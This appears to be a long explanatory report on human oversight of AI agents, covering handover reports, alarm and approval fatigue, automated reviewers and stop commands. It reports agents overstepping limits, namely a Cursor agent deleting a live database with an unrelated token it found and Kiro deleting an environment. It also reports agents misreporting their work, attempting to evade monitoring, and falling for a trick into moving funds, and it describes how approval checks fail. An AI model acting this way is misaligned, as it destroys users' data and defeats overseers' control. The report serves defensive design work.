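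Layering the detail in a report reduces reading time. The operator first sees a summary of a line or two, and can open the supporting evidence and then the full log. She may never open either, so the summary must include anything that would change her next decision. If the agent decides what to include, it can still leave out a half-deleted folder. It is safer for the harness to add certain facts automatically from the log, such as deletions, failed commands and required checks that did not run.

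Linking each claim to its log entry solves part of the accuracy problem, but a link does not prove that the claim follows from the evidence. "Backups are intact" could link to a genuine folder listing, which doesn't show whether the files are undamaged. The agent must not be able to edit the log, since Zhang also found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of sessions. Software can check some claims without the operator's help. It could compare the numbers in a model's description with those in its code, which would have exposed Fable 5.2's false descriptions, or count the tests before and after a conversion.

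Barnes and colleagues recommend transparency in both directions, so that the agent also knows the operator's goals and can keep up as they change. In their example, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, and the robot falls behind schedule just as the job becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and see what new plan it proposes, or suggest sending a drone and have the agent work out the consequences. Either way, she learns more than she would from a longer defence of the original plan. The SAT experiments did not test this kind of exchange.

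If the on-call engineer had told the agent that she planned to restore a customer's files from backup at 04:00, the agent would have had a reason to put "backups not opened" at the top of its report. The harness could have added "disk 61% full at 02:15, now 88%". With both lines at 03:30, she would have had half an hour to test a backup and find out what was filling the disk.

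## Handover reports between people and agents

When the on-call engineer reads her agent's report at 03:30, she can fill some of its gaps from memory because she gave the instruction about the backups. The colleague who takes over at 07:00 doesn't have that memory, so he has to work out the situation from whatever she and the agent leave behind, while the disk keeps filling up.

Information is lost at a change of shift because no single source has all of it. A system log keeps exact times, but only for the events someone set it up to record. It may show that an engineer restarted a service at 02:40, but not that a customer had phoned to complain, or that she meant to check the service again at 08:00. The engineer knows her reasons and plans, but after a night of interruptions she has forgotten some of the details. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull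 and colleagues, 2026) cites research on junior doctors preparing for handover, who were more likely to rely on memory for facts that took longer to check, and made more errors as a result.

The person taking over is often in a poor position to notice what a handover leaves out. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, a hospital doctor starting a night shift becomes responsible for more patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues.

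Agents also take over work when nobody is left to ask. *Soei* (2026), which presents a system for supervising teams of coding agents, traced 292 cases in which one work session read a file that another had written. The median gap between writing and reading was nearly nine days, and only 4.5% were ten minutes or less.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals use standard handover formats so that tired staff don't have to decide what to include. One such format is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse using it might report that a patient's blood pressure is falling, that he had surgery yesterday, that she suspects internal bleeding and that a surgeon should see him now. Her suspicion and her advice are judgements that a monitor would not have recorded.

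I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The contingency plans cover what to do if the patient gets worse. In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points, as in a read-back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a large study of I-PASS among junior doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted medical errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted again during the same months of the next year. Research nurses searched patients' records, incident reports and staff reports for errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

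Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4). Harm that did not result from an error barely changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier or that the nurses had become less thorough.

The study had no separate control group, so it cannot prove that the programme caused the improvement, but the hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside event an unlikely explanation. The research nurses also knew whether they were collecting data from before or after the change. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of the original total, did not fall significantly.

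The I-PASS programme included much more than five headings, which is the study's most important limit for anyone designing an AI agent. The doctors attended a workshop, practised in role-play and received feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handovers. The study cannot separate the effects of these parts. An agent that arranges its report under the I-PASS headings copies only the format, and there is no good reason to expect a 23% drop in errors from the format alone.

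Better handovers also do not always measurably improve outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of the nine elements they checked were still better than before, but they found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. Such events may be too rare, or depend too little on handovers, for a study of that size to detect a difference.

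### Combining the log with the worker's account

I-PASS prompts people to cover the right topics, but they still have to remember the facts. Bishop and colleagues built software that compares the worker's account with the system log before anyone writes the report. It works in five steps:

1. Extract the facts. Fixed rules turn log entries into facts of set types, such as where a person is or what a patient needs. A language model rewrites the worker's free text in standard phrases, and fixed rules turn those into facts of the same types.
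2. Match them. The software finds facts from the two sources that concern the same person or thing. A language model helps with vague references, such as "someone to the north".
3. Mark each fact as corroborated if both sources support it, single-source if only one does, or conflicting if they cannot both be right. The software keeps both versions of a conflicting fact.
4. Remove facts that later events have superseded. If a patient needed a medicine and then received it, the need disappears.
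5. Write the report. A language model receives the remaining facts, grouped by place and person, and puts them into a fixed template.

In an invented example, Marta is finishing a night shift at a water-treatment plant. Her note and the plant's log overlap only in part:

| Plant log | Marta's note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 4 needed chlorine at 02:30 and received it at 03:10 | No mention | Log only; the software removes the need |
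| Valve 7 closed at 05:15 | "Valve 7 is closed" | Corroborated |
| Pump 2 started at 04:40 | "Pump 2 is off" | Conflicting; the software keeps both |
| No entry | "Keep valve 7 closed until the diver is out" | Note only |

Marta may have forgotten that she restarted pump 2, or a colleague may have switched it off by hand, which the log does not record. The day operator can find out by looking at the pump, but he will only think to look if the report shows that Marta's account and the log disagree. A report that gave only the log's version would be correct if Marta forgot, but wrong if a colleague switched the pump off.

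The instruction about the diver matters most because it could save a life, but it can't be confirmed from the log. If the software kept only corroborated facts, it would drop the instruction. It could also miss the instruction at the first step, because it can only extract the types of fact its designers defined. Bishop and colleagues' version covers locations and needs, such as a medicine or a message, but has no type for a prohibition. Unless a plant added one, the instruction could be left out of the report, much as blockers were weakened in handovers between agents.

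### A test on 13 unfinished games

Bishop and colleagues tested the software with a computer game loosely based on a hospital floor. Thirteen students each had ten minutes to look after five patients in different rooms. They fetched items from storerooms and carried messages between patients and staff, with a memory task halfway through to distract them. Nobody could finish in time. Each student then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game.

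The log recorded movements, meetings, and items collected or delivered, but not what the characters said. A student might therefore know that a patient was waiting for a message even though the log showed only that the two had met.

For each of the 13 unfinished games, the researchers compared five reports. The student wrote one, and a language model wrote another by summarising both sources directly. The software wrote the other three. It used both sources for a short report covering only what remained to be done and for a report including everything known, and it used the log alone for the third.

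They scored the reports by how much searching each would save a successor. For each patient, a report earned credit for giving the patient's location, what the patient needed and where to get it. Vague information earned part of the credit. If a patient could be in any of five rooms and the report narrowed this to two, it earned 1 − 2/5, or 60%, of the credit for location. False statements counted separately, each costing about as much as the search for the correct fact. A combined score put the two together:

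combined cost = (*C* − *S*) + 3*M*

Here *C* is the effort of searching with no report, *S* is the effort the report saves and *M* is the effort its misinformation wastes. The researchers chose the factor of three by judgement, reasoning that a successor sent to the wrong room has wasted a trip and must still search. They used this score only for description and ran their statistical tests on *S* and *M* separately.

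| Report | Sources | Median combined cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own | Student's memory | 1,151 |
| Direct summary by a language model | Both | 773 |
| Software, short version | Both | 370 |
| Software, full version | Both | 361 |
| Software, log only | Log | 275 |

The short software report saved a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the student's own report. It also saved significantly more than the log-only report, so the students contributed useful facts that the log lacked. The full version also included completed work, but it did not save significantly more searching than the short one.

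The students also introduced mistakes. The median penalty for misinformation was 136 units in their own reports, 46 in the short software report and zero in the log-only report. The software could correct a misremembered room if the log showed the right one, but it could not check what a character had said. The log-only report therefore had the lowest combined cost, although it saved less searching. A smaller penalty for false statements could change the ranking.

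Direct summarisation saved about as much searching as the software, but its misinformation carried a penalty of 180 units, four times that of the short software report and higher than that of the students' own reports. Bishop and colleagues examined the false statements and found that the model had repeated the students' mistakes and added many claims that appeared in neither source.

All of these machine-written reports came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model. When the researchers repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the software's advantage disappeared. Direct summaries had a median combined cost of 203, compared with 233 for the software's short reports, and the scoring detected no misinformation in at least half of the reports of each kind. On this evidence, a team with a strong model has little reason to expect the software's extra steps to make reports more accurate.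 It might still want them because the software leaves a list of facts, sources and conflicts that someone can inspect after an incident.

The students' reports varied widely, which the averages don't show. The best had a combined cost of 22.5, lower than any machine-written report in the study, including those from the newer model. The worst had a combined cost of over 2,000.

The two sources may complement each other less in real work than they did in the game. The game's designers deliberately kept conversations out of the log, so combining the sources was bound to add something. The log was also always correct, whereas a real log may show a command that never took effect, as the light at Three Mile Island did. Nobody continued a game from any of the reports, so the scores estimate how useful a report would be but do not measure whether a successor would understand it or act on it.

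The scoring also gives no credit for advice, and Bishop and colleagues' software discards most of it. On average, 35% of the clauses in a student's report passed on experience, such as "Focus on one patient at a time", and in one report 66% did. The students were new to the game and may have valued such tips more than an experienced nurse would, but experienced workers also pass on warnings and plans.

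Another serious gap in the software's final reports is that they do not show where each fact came from. The software stores each fact's source and any conflict, but the report template has no labels for them. The day operator at Marta's plant could read "Valve 7 is closed" and "Pump 2 is off" with no sign that the log supports one and contradicts the other.

The display in *Soei* marks an agent's claims of finished work green if verified, amber if unverified and red if contested. Bishop and colleagues propose a similar handover report that lists the checked state of the task, followed by the worker's own advice, labelled as unverified. At the plant, the instruction about the diver should still come first, verified or not, because the day operator needs it before he touches the valve.

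### AI-drafted notes in hospitals

Doctors and nurses have tested AI-drafted handover notes on real patients' records. These studies are closer to safety operations than a game is, but most of them used models that are now old, and few followed what happened to the patients.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared handover notes written by AI and by doctors for 50 patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Three emergency doctors rated every note. The paper gives a "rate of incorrectness" of 9.6% for the AI notes and 2.0% for the doctors' notes. These figures exactly match the percentage by which the average correctness scores fell short of the maximum of five, so they are probably not the share of notes with an error. A clearer measure is the share of individual correctness ratings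 below five, which was 35% for the AI notes and 9% for the doctors' notes.

The reviewers also judged how much harm each note could do if nobody corrected it. In 8.7% of ratings, they judged that missing information in the AI note could cause harm at the second most serious of five levels, and in 7.3% that faulty reasoning could. No doctor-written note received that rating for either problem, and no note of either kind received the most serious rating. Automatic measures of text similarity scored the AI notes higher than the doctors' notes, so a hospital that relied on those measures would have chosen the notes its own doctors considered less safe.

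Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, evaluated GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found that 47% of the summaries left out something clinically relevant, 42% contained invented information and 10% contained inaccuracies. The summaries covered whole visits and were not written for a change of shift.

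In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (Genes, Simon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 50 summaries in the I-PASS format, and emergency staff raised safety concerns about 6% of them. The staff answered a survey during their shifts, so they may have missed errors that a slower comparison with the record would have revealed.

Omissions also outnumbered invented details in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected 147 sets of comments from ten doctors. An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. To find it, the reviewer has to know the patient already or go back to the record, and the summary was meant to make going back unnecessary. A changed word can also do harm. In one case, the AI summary described a patient's moderate heart-valve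 disease as "severe".

Spoken handovers create a further risk because people discuss actions before they take them. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Several times, a summary listed a medicine as given when a doctor had mentioned it as under consideration or ready to give. A doctor at the receiving hospital who relied on that summary might not give a medicine the patient still needed. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven included times that the model had inferred.

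The summaries still averaged 4.6 out of 5, but that score deserves little weight because pairs of raters agreed only slightly better than chance. Raters also marked some reasonable inferences as inventions, such as a likely diagnosis that nobody on the call had named. In a handover, that label matters less than whether the next doctor can tell that the model made the inference.

The largest trial covered everyday nursing work. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in three Taiwanese hospitals that drafts a handover for each patient from the electronic record. A nurse has to review and confirm every draft. The average time per patient was 3.5 to 4.3 minutes before the change, depending on the hospital and shift, and 1.2 to 2.5 minutes afterwards. The earlier figures come from a single month, so the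 exact saving is uncertain.

Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, again depending on the hospital, shift and month. The researchers did not record whether an edit corrected a dangerous mistake, added a detail or changed the wording, so these figures are not error rates. They show that most drafts were not ready to use as they stood, but not how many errors the nurses missed.

During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team told it not to add new values and required nurses to check its work, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. The same solution would suit most control room readings, because having a language model retype a number has little benefit.

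The Taiwanese system also has the model draft the recommendations from the record, whereas the old form left that section blank for the nurse. A nurse may know that a patient hides his tablets or becomes confused after dark, even if nobody has written it down. She can still add this, but she spends only one or two minutes reviewing each draft, and a list that looks complete gives her little reason to think about what is missing. It might help to ask for her own recommendations before showing her the draft, though the trial did not test this.

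## Warnings and approval requests that go unattended

The request that the on-call engineer's colleague approved was one of dozens that night. It clearly named the right folder and stayed on the screen until the colleague clicked "Approve". But the earlier requests had all been harmless, this one looked just like them, and the colleague was busy with the handover report when it arrived.

People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous, according to research cited by the National Academies committee. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit because the dialogs resembled familiar ones. People also automate a task partly so that they can do something else, and they pay less attention to the automation while they do it.

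A long run without trouble makes all of this worse. This is the automation conundrum again, which grows with both the system's reliability and the amount of work people hand over. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a night. If one request in 50 is dangerous, she has two to find each night on average. If one in 5,000 is dangerous, she finds at most one every 50 nights on average, and on the other 49, approving everything unread would have done no harm.

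### What control rooms learned about alarms

Industrial plants had this problem long before AI agents. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before it, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. In the last ten minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, about one every two seconds. The Institution of Chemical Engineers notes that the alarms came so often that operators cancelled them as a nuisance, without necessarily recognising what they were.

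The International Society of Automation's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, sets targets for the average number of alarms per operator. Exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes the standard as basing these targets on the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the problem, correct it and check that the correction worked. Dunn and Sands, who chair the committee responsible for the standard, give the usual figures in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*: fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, about twelve is the most an operator can manage, and more than thirty is very likely to be too demanding. They acknowledge that not everyone agrees with these numbers.

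Twelve alarms an hour leaves five minutes for each. But alarms can arrive in dangerous bursts that an average doesn't show, so the industry also counts alarm floods. IChemE defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received more than 27 times the number of alarms that marks the start of a flood.

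The main remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs to act on. HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response. Dunn and Sands would move purely informational messages to a separate list of "alerts", and they report that a systematic review often removes half of a plant's alarms. They also recommend ranking the remaining alarms by how urgently the operator must act and what she can still prevent. In some plants, this changed 80% of alarm priorities, mostly to lower ones.

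Removing alarms doesn't always help much. At a petrochemical plant described by HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and operators received about one alarm a minute. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, but the average rate fell by only 26%, to about 44 an hour. This is still well above the level that Dunn and Sands consider too demanding.

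Some of these methods would suit agents. For example, "Backup finished" belongs on the list of alerts. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, and Dunn and Sands reduce these to one alarm by waiting 60 seconds before clearing it. A harness could similarly combine six requests to restart the same service into one. The recommended rates are harder to transfer because the standard was written for equipment faults. An operator may approve a familiar command in seconds but take much longer than five minutes to judge an unfamiliar script.

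### AI support in a simulated control room

AI could also help operators deal with a flood of warnings by telling them what to do first. Two experiments tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with a program trained by trial and error, and was not a language-model agent. It suggested procedures and valve settings, which a person then carried out.

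Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups and built 80 alarms into the plant. One group had unranked alarms and the other three had alarms coloured by priority. In the first scenario, the unranked group rated help in telling priorities apart at 2.8 on average, while the others rated it at 4.3 to 4.4. The difference was similar or larger in the later scenarios when the ranked group also used paper procedures. This is unsurprising, since the unranked group was rating help it hadn't received. The group with AI support rated its alarms and procedures no better than a group with on-screen procedures and ranked alarms. These scores measure how helpful people found the tools, not how well they ran the plant.

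In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared the performance of 47 chemical engineering students, some with AI support and some without. The supported group reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, followed the operating instructions more accurately and reported less workload. Serious consequences, such as a plant shutdown, were about equally common in both groups. Eye tracking showed that the supported group looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the written procedure.

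The effect on situation awareness is less clear. With AI support, awareness rose according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its results section. A decrease would fit the eye tracking and the automation conundrum, since someone who follows a good suggestion has less need to work out what is wrong. But the measurement is doubtful. In their experiment, Amazu and colleagues asked most participants which alarm they should check first and why, but asked those with AI support what the AI's suggestion was about. If Abbas and colleagues used the same questions, their scores with and without AI support aren't comparable.

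Neither experiment shows what happens when the AI's advice is wrong, because the advice was close to ideal for the faults the researchers had chosen. The scenarios also lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, so they can't show whether operators become complacent after months of good advice.

### How approval requests become routine

Approval requests should be easier to handle than alarms because the agent waits for an answer, but answering them repeatedly leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, asks before it runs most commands or changes files in its manual mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

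Users grant 97% of approval requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Software practitioners' own accounts are better evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some said that their care had slipped over the months, that they approved prompts they recognised almost automatically, and that in a hurry they sometimes didn't review the work at all.

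Many approval requests are hard to judge even when someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in that script.

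People tire of approval prompts and turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

Plants have had similar trouble with operators who silence alarms and forget them. Dunn and Sands describe a better arrangement called shelving, in which the operator silences an alarm and the system controls when it comes back. They also recommend reviewing the alarms that operators shelve most often. A "don't ask again" choice could likewise expire at the end of the shift and appear on a list that the next operator sees.

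Users can still oversee an agent without approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. But interrupting only works if the user is watching, and someone with three other alerts open may not be.

### The planted command

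In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm because only the displayed text was different. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

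Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated reviewer, a separate AI model that can block an agent's actions. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Anthropic reported how many commands only one of them caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
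| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the automated reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They may have caught fewer because those commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

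Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, that people review requests less closely as they receive more of them. But Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the planted command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

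Fatigue during the session explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the beginning. Some may have formed the habit of approving commands in earlier work, and some may not have understood the commands. Others may have had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study and a deletion would not have affected their own files. A plant operator who knows which pump supplies the hospital has a much better reason to check a command before approving it.

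Anthropic also makes and sells the product that did better in its experiment. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the experiment compared the automated reviewer with inattentive people, not with a careful engineer who reads each command. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automated reviewer missed 17%. At the time, Anthropic called the reviewer "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

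Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. These were users' own projects, so one objection to the experiment doesn't apply here. But users chose which mode to work in, and the two groups may have given their agents different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

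### Steps and plans

Users who approve 97% of single requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. One explanation is that plans are better suited to review. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, before any work has begun, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A request to run one command gives her much less to compare.

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorise individual operations, while the harm occurs at the level of outcomes. A record could contain forty-seven approvals and still not show their combined effect. Suppose that at one o'clock Dana, the night analyst, lets her agent give an outside contractor access to a shared folder. At three, she lets it copy the week's login records into the same folder. Each request is reasonable on its own, but approving both gives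 the contractor access to the records. Reading the second request more carefully wouldn't help her, because it doesn't mention the contractor.

The 39% may have other explanations. People may reject a plan because they prefer another design, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to ask for a change. Plans are also rarer than single requests, so users may not have tired of them yet. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because work hasn't started, whereas rejecting a command can stall a half-finished job. And people who ask for a plan may be more careful to begin with. Any of these could produce the same figures even if plans were no better at exposing danger.

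To find out, someone would have to put the same dangerous action in a plan and in a single request, then compare how often people notice it. The plan's length would matter, because a harmful line on page four could be as easy to miss as the fiftieth prompt. A plan wouldn't necessarily have helped Dana, because the two requests could belong to separate tasks. The prompt itself would need to state the consequence: "Copy login records to a folder that one outside contractor can read."

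### The Kiro outage

Organisations often require a second person to approve a risky change, but that protection is lost if the software treats an agent as if it were the engineer who started it. In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

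Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the disruption was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

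Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have made the same mistake, but an engineer who types a command to delete a live environment has at least read it. An agent using the engineer's permissions may satisfy the access rule without anyone reading the command. Neither account makes clear whether the engineer saw the command in this case.

Wang and colleagues, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe Kiro as having "bypassed" the two-person sign-off. The employees' account suggests that the system never requested a sign-off. An organisation that believed the first account might try to make its agents more obedient, which would not add the missing check.

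AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This restores a second check only if the reviewer reads what they approve. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without the required scrutiny. If agents send a reviewer dozens of changes an hour, the second approval could become as routine as the first.

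### Asking less often and making the request count

Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. The person reads the five carefully but approves the dangerous one among the hundreds out of habit. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. If a selective guard shows the operator 70% of dangerous actions and she catches 17% of those, she catches about 12% of all dangerous actions. If a guard shows her everything, and the number of requests lowers her catch rate to 5%, she catches less than half as many. At these catch rates, the selective guard would do better as long as it showed her more than about 30% of the dangerous actions.

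Since 12% is still poor, the requests themselves also need to improve. Giving irreversible actions their own form of request has the clearest rationale of the available changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that how well a security warning works depends strongly on its design. A request to delete the engineer's folder could name the folder, state that no other copy exists and make the operator type the folder's name. If operators had to do this for every request, they would soon do it automatically, so a team should keep it for the few actions that nobody can undo. The harness should also work out the consequences itself, because an agent that misunderstands a folder will also describe it wrongly in the request.

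*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests sorting actions by risk, so that some proceed automatically, others need approval and a few are never allowed. It also recommends checkpoints that let people undo mistakes, so that fewer actions need approval. These proposals are based on how developers work, and the study did not test whether they improve decisions.

Automated screening has the strongest measurements behind it. Anthropic's reviewer first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then examines whatever the filter stopped more carefully. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. In most cases where it missed a dangerous action, it detected the danger but misread something the user had said as permission, so screening depends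 on clear instructions as much as the agent does. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the shared history.

The main objection to screening is that it gives people less practice at catching dangerous actions. If a team's agents attempt one a week and screening stops 89%, a person will face one about every nine weeks. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were also worst at catching the commands that screening missed, and caught six out of 116. Screening is still worthwhile, because the testers missed far more without it. But a manager shouldn't count on the person who reviews the remaining commands as a strong second defence.

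Teams can deliberately restore the practice that operators lose to automation. The National Academies committee cites studies in which periods of manual work kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. An operator could spend half an hour of each shift deciding on requests before seeing the automated verdict, while the automated check still blocks anything dangerous she approves. A team could also use Anthropic's method of occasionally planting a harmless fake command, so that operators see dangerous-looking requests more often. Neither idea has been tested with people who supervise agents in safety operations, and a badly run version could teach operators to assume that any alarming request is only a test.

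## Corrections and stop commands that arrive too late

Once the on-call engineer's colleague had approved the deletion, the only way to save the backups was to stop it in time. For a stop command to work, the operator has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and send the command, and the agent has to receive it, interpret it and halt. Something then has to confirm that the action has ended. A correction such as "not that folder, the other one" goes through the same steps, but it takes longer to type and gives the agent more to misread.

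### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system.

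When the agent's login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway. According to a post on bubbles.town, it got access with a token, a digital key to a service, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

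Jer Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway deleted the data in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Some details come from the agent's own account, so they need the same caution as the confession Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin.

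The table compares those nine seconds with the time an operator might need. All the times are assumptions, in seconds.

| Stage | Watching, types "stop" | Watching, presses a stop button | Looks back after a minute, presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the command | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Read and understand it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decide to stop it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Send the stop command | 3 | 1 | 1 |
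| Software receives it and halts the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 69 |

An operator who read quickly might have pressed a stop button within nine seconds, but she probably still wouldn't have saved the database. Once Railway had accepted the deletion call, stopping Cursor would have made no difference unless Railway could also cancel the deletion. A stop command has to reach whatever is carrying out the action, which may no longer be the agent.

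### Stop commands that wait or miss their target

If a harness delivers messages only between steps, the agent doesn't receive a stop command until the current step ends. The delay is often longer than operators would expect from the average step length, because a command is more likely to be sent during a long step than a short one.

Suppose an agent reads commands only between steps, and it makes nine look-ups of two seconds each and then runs a deletion that takes 102 seconds. A stop command that arrives at a random moment will wait 43.5 seconds on average, because the deletion takes up 85% of the two minutes. A team might expect only six seconds, which is half the average step length of 12 seconds. In general, if *L* is the length of a step and E means the average over all steps, the average wait is E[*L*²] / 2E[*L*]. Operators are most likely to send a stop command when they see something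 alarming, such as a long deletion, rather than at a random moment.

The command may also reach one agent but not the agents it has delegated work to. If the on-call engineer's agent has passed part of the deletion to a second agent, the first can halt and truthfully report that it has stopped while the second keeps deleting. The first agent could forward the command, but only before it halts. The harness is better placed to stop both, provided it keeps a list of every agent it has started.

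Work waiting in a queue is even easier to miss. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent that an attacker tricked into moving funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Stopping an agent without clearing its queue may only postpone the harm until someone restarts the agent.

### Pause, cancel and undo

A stop command that arrives in time can still be ambiguous. Suppose an agent has deleted 40 of 100 folders when the operator types "stop":

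| Meaning | The 60 remaining folders | The 40 deleted folders |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent keeps them on its list and waits | They stay deleted |
| Cancel | The agent drops them from its list | They stay deleted |
| Undo | The agent drops them from its list | The agent restores them |

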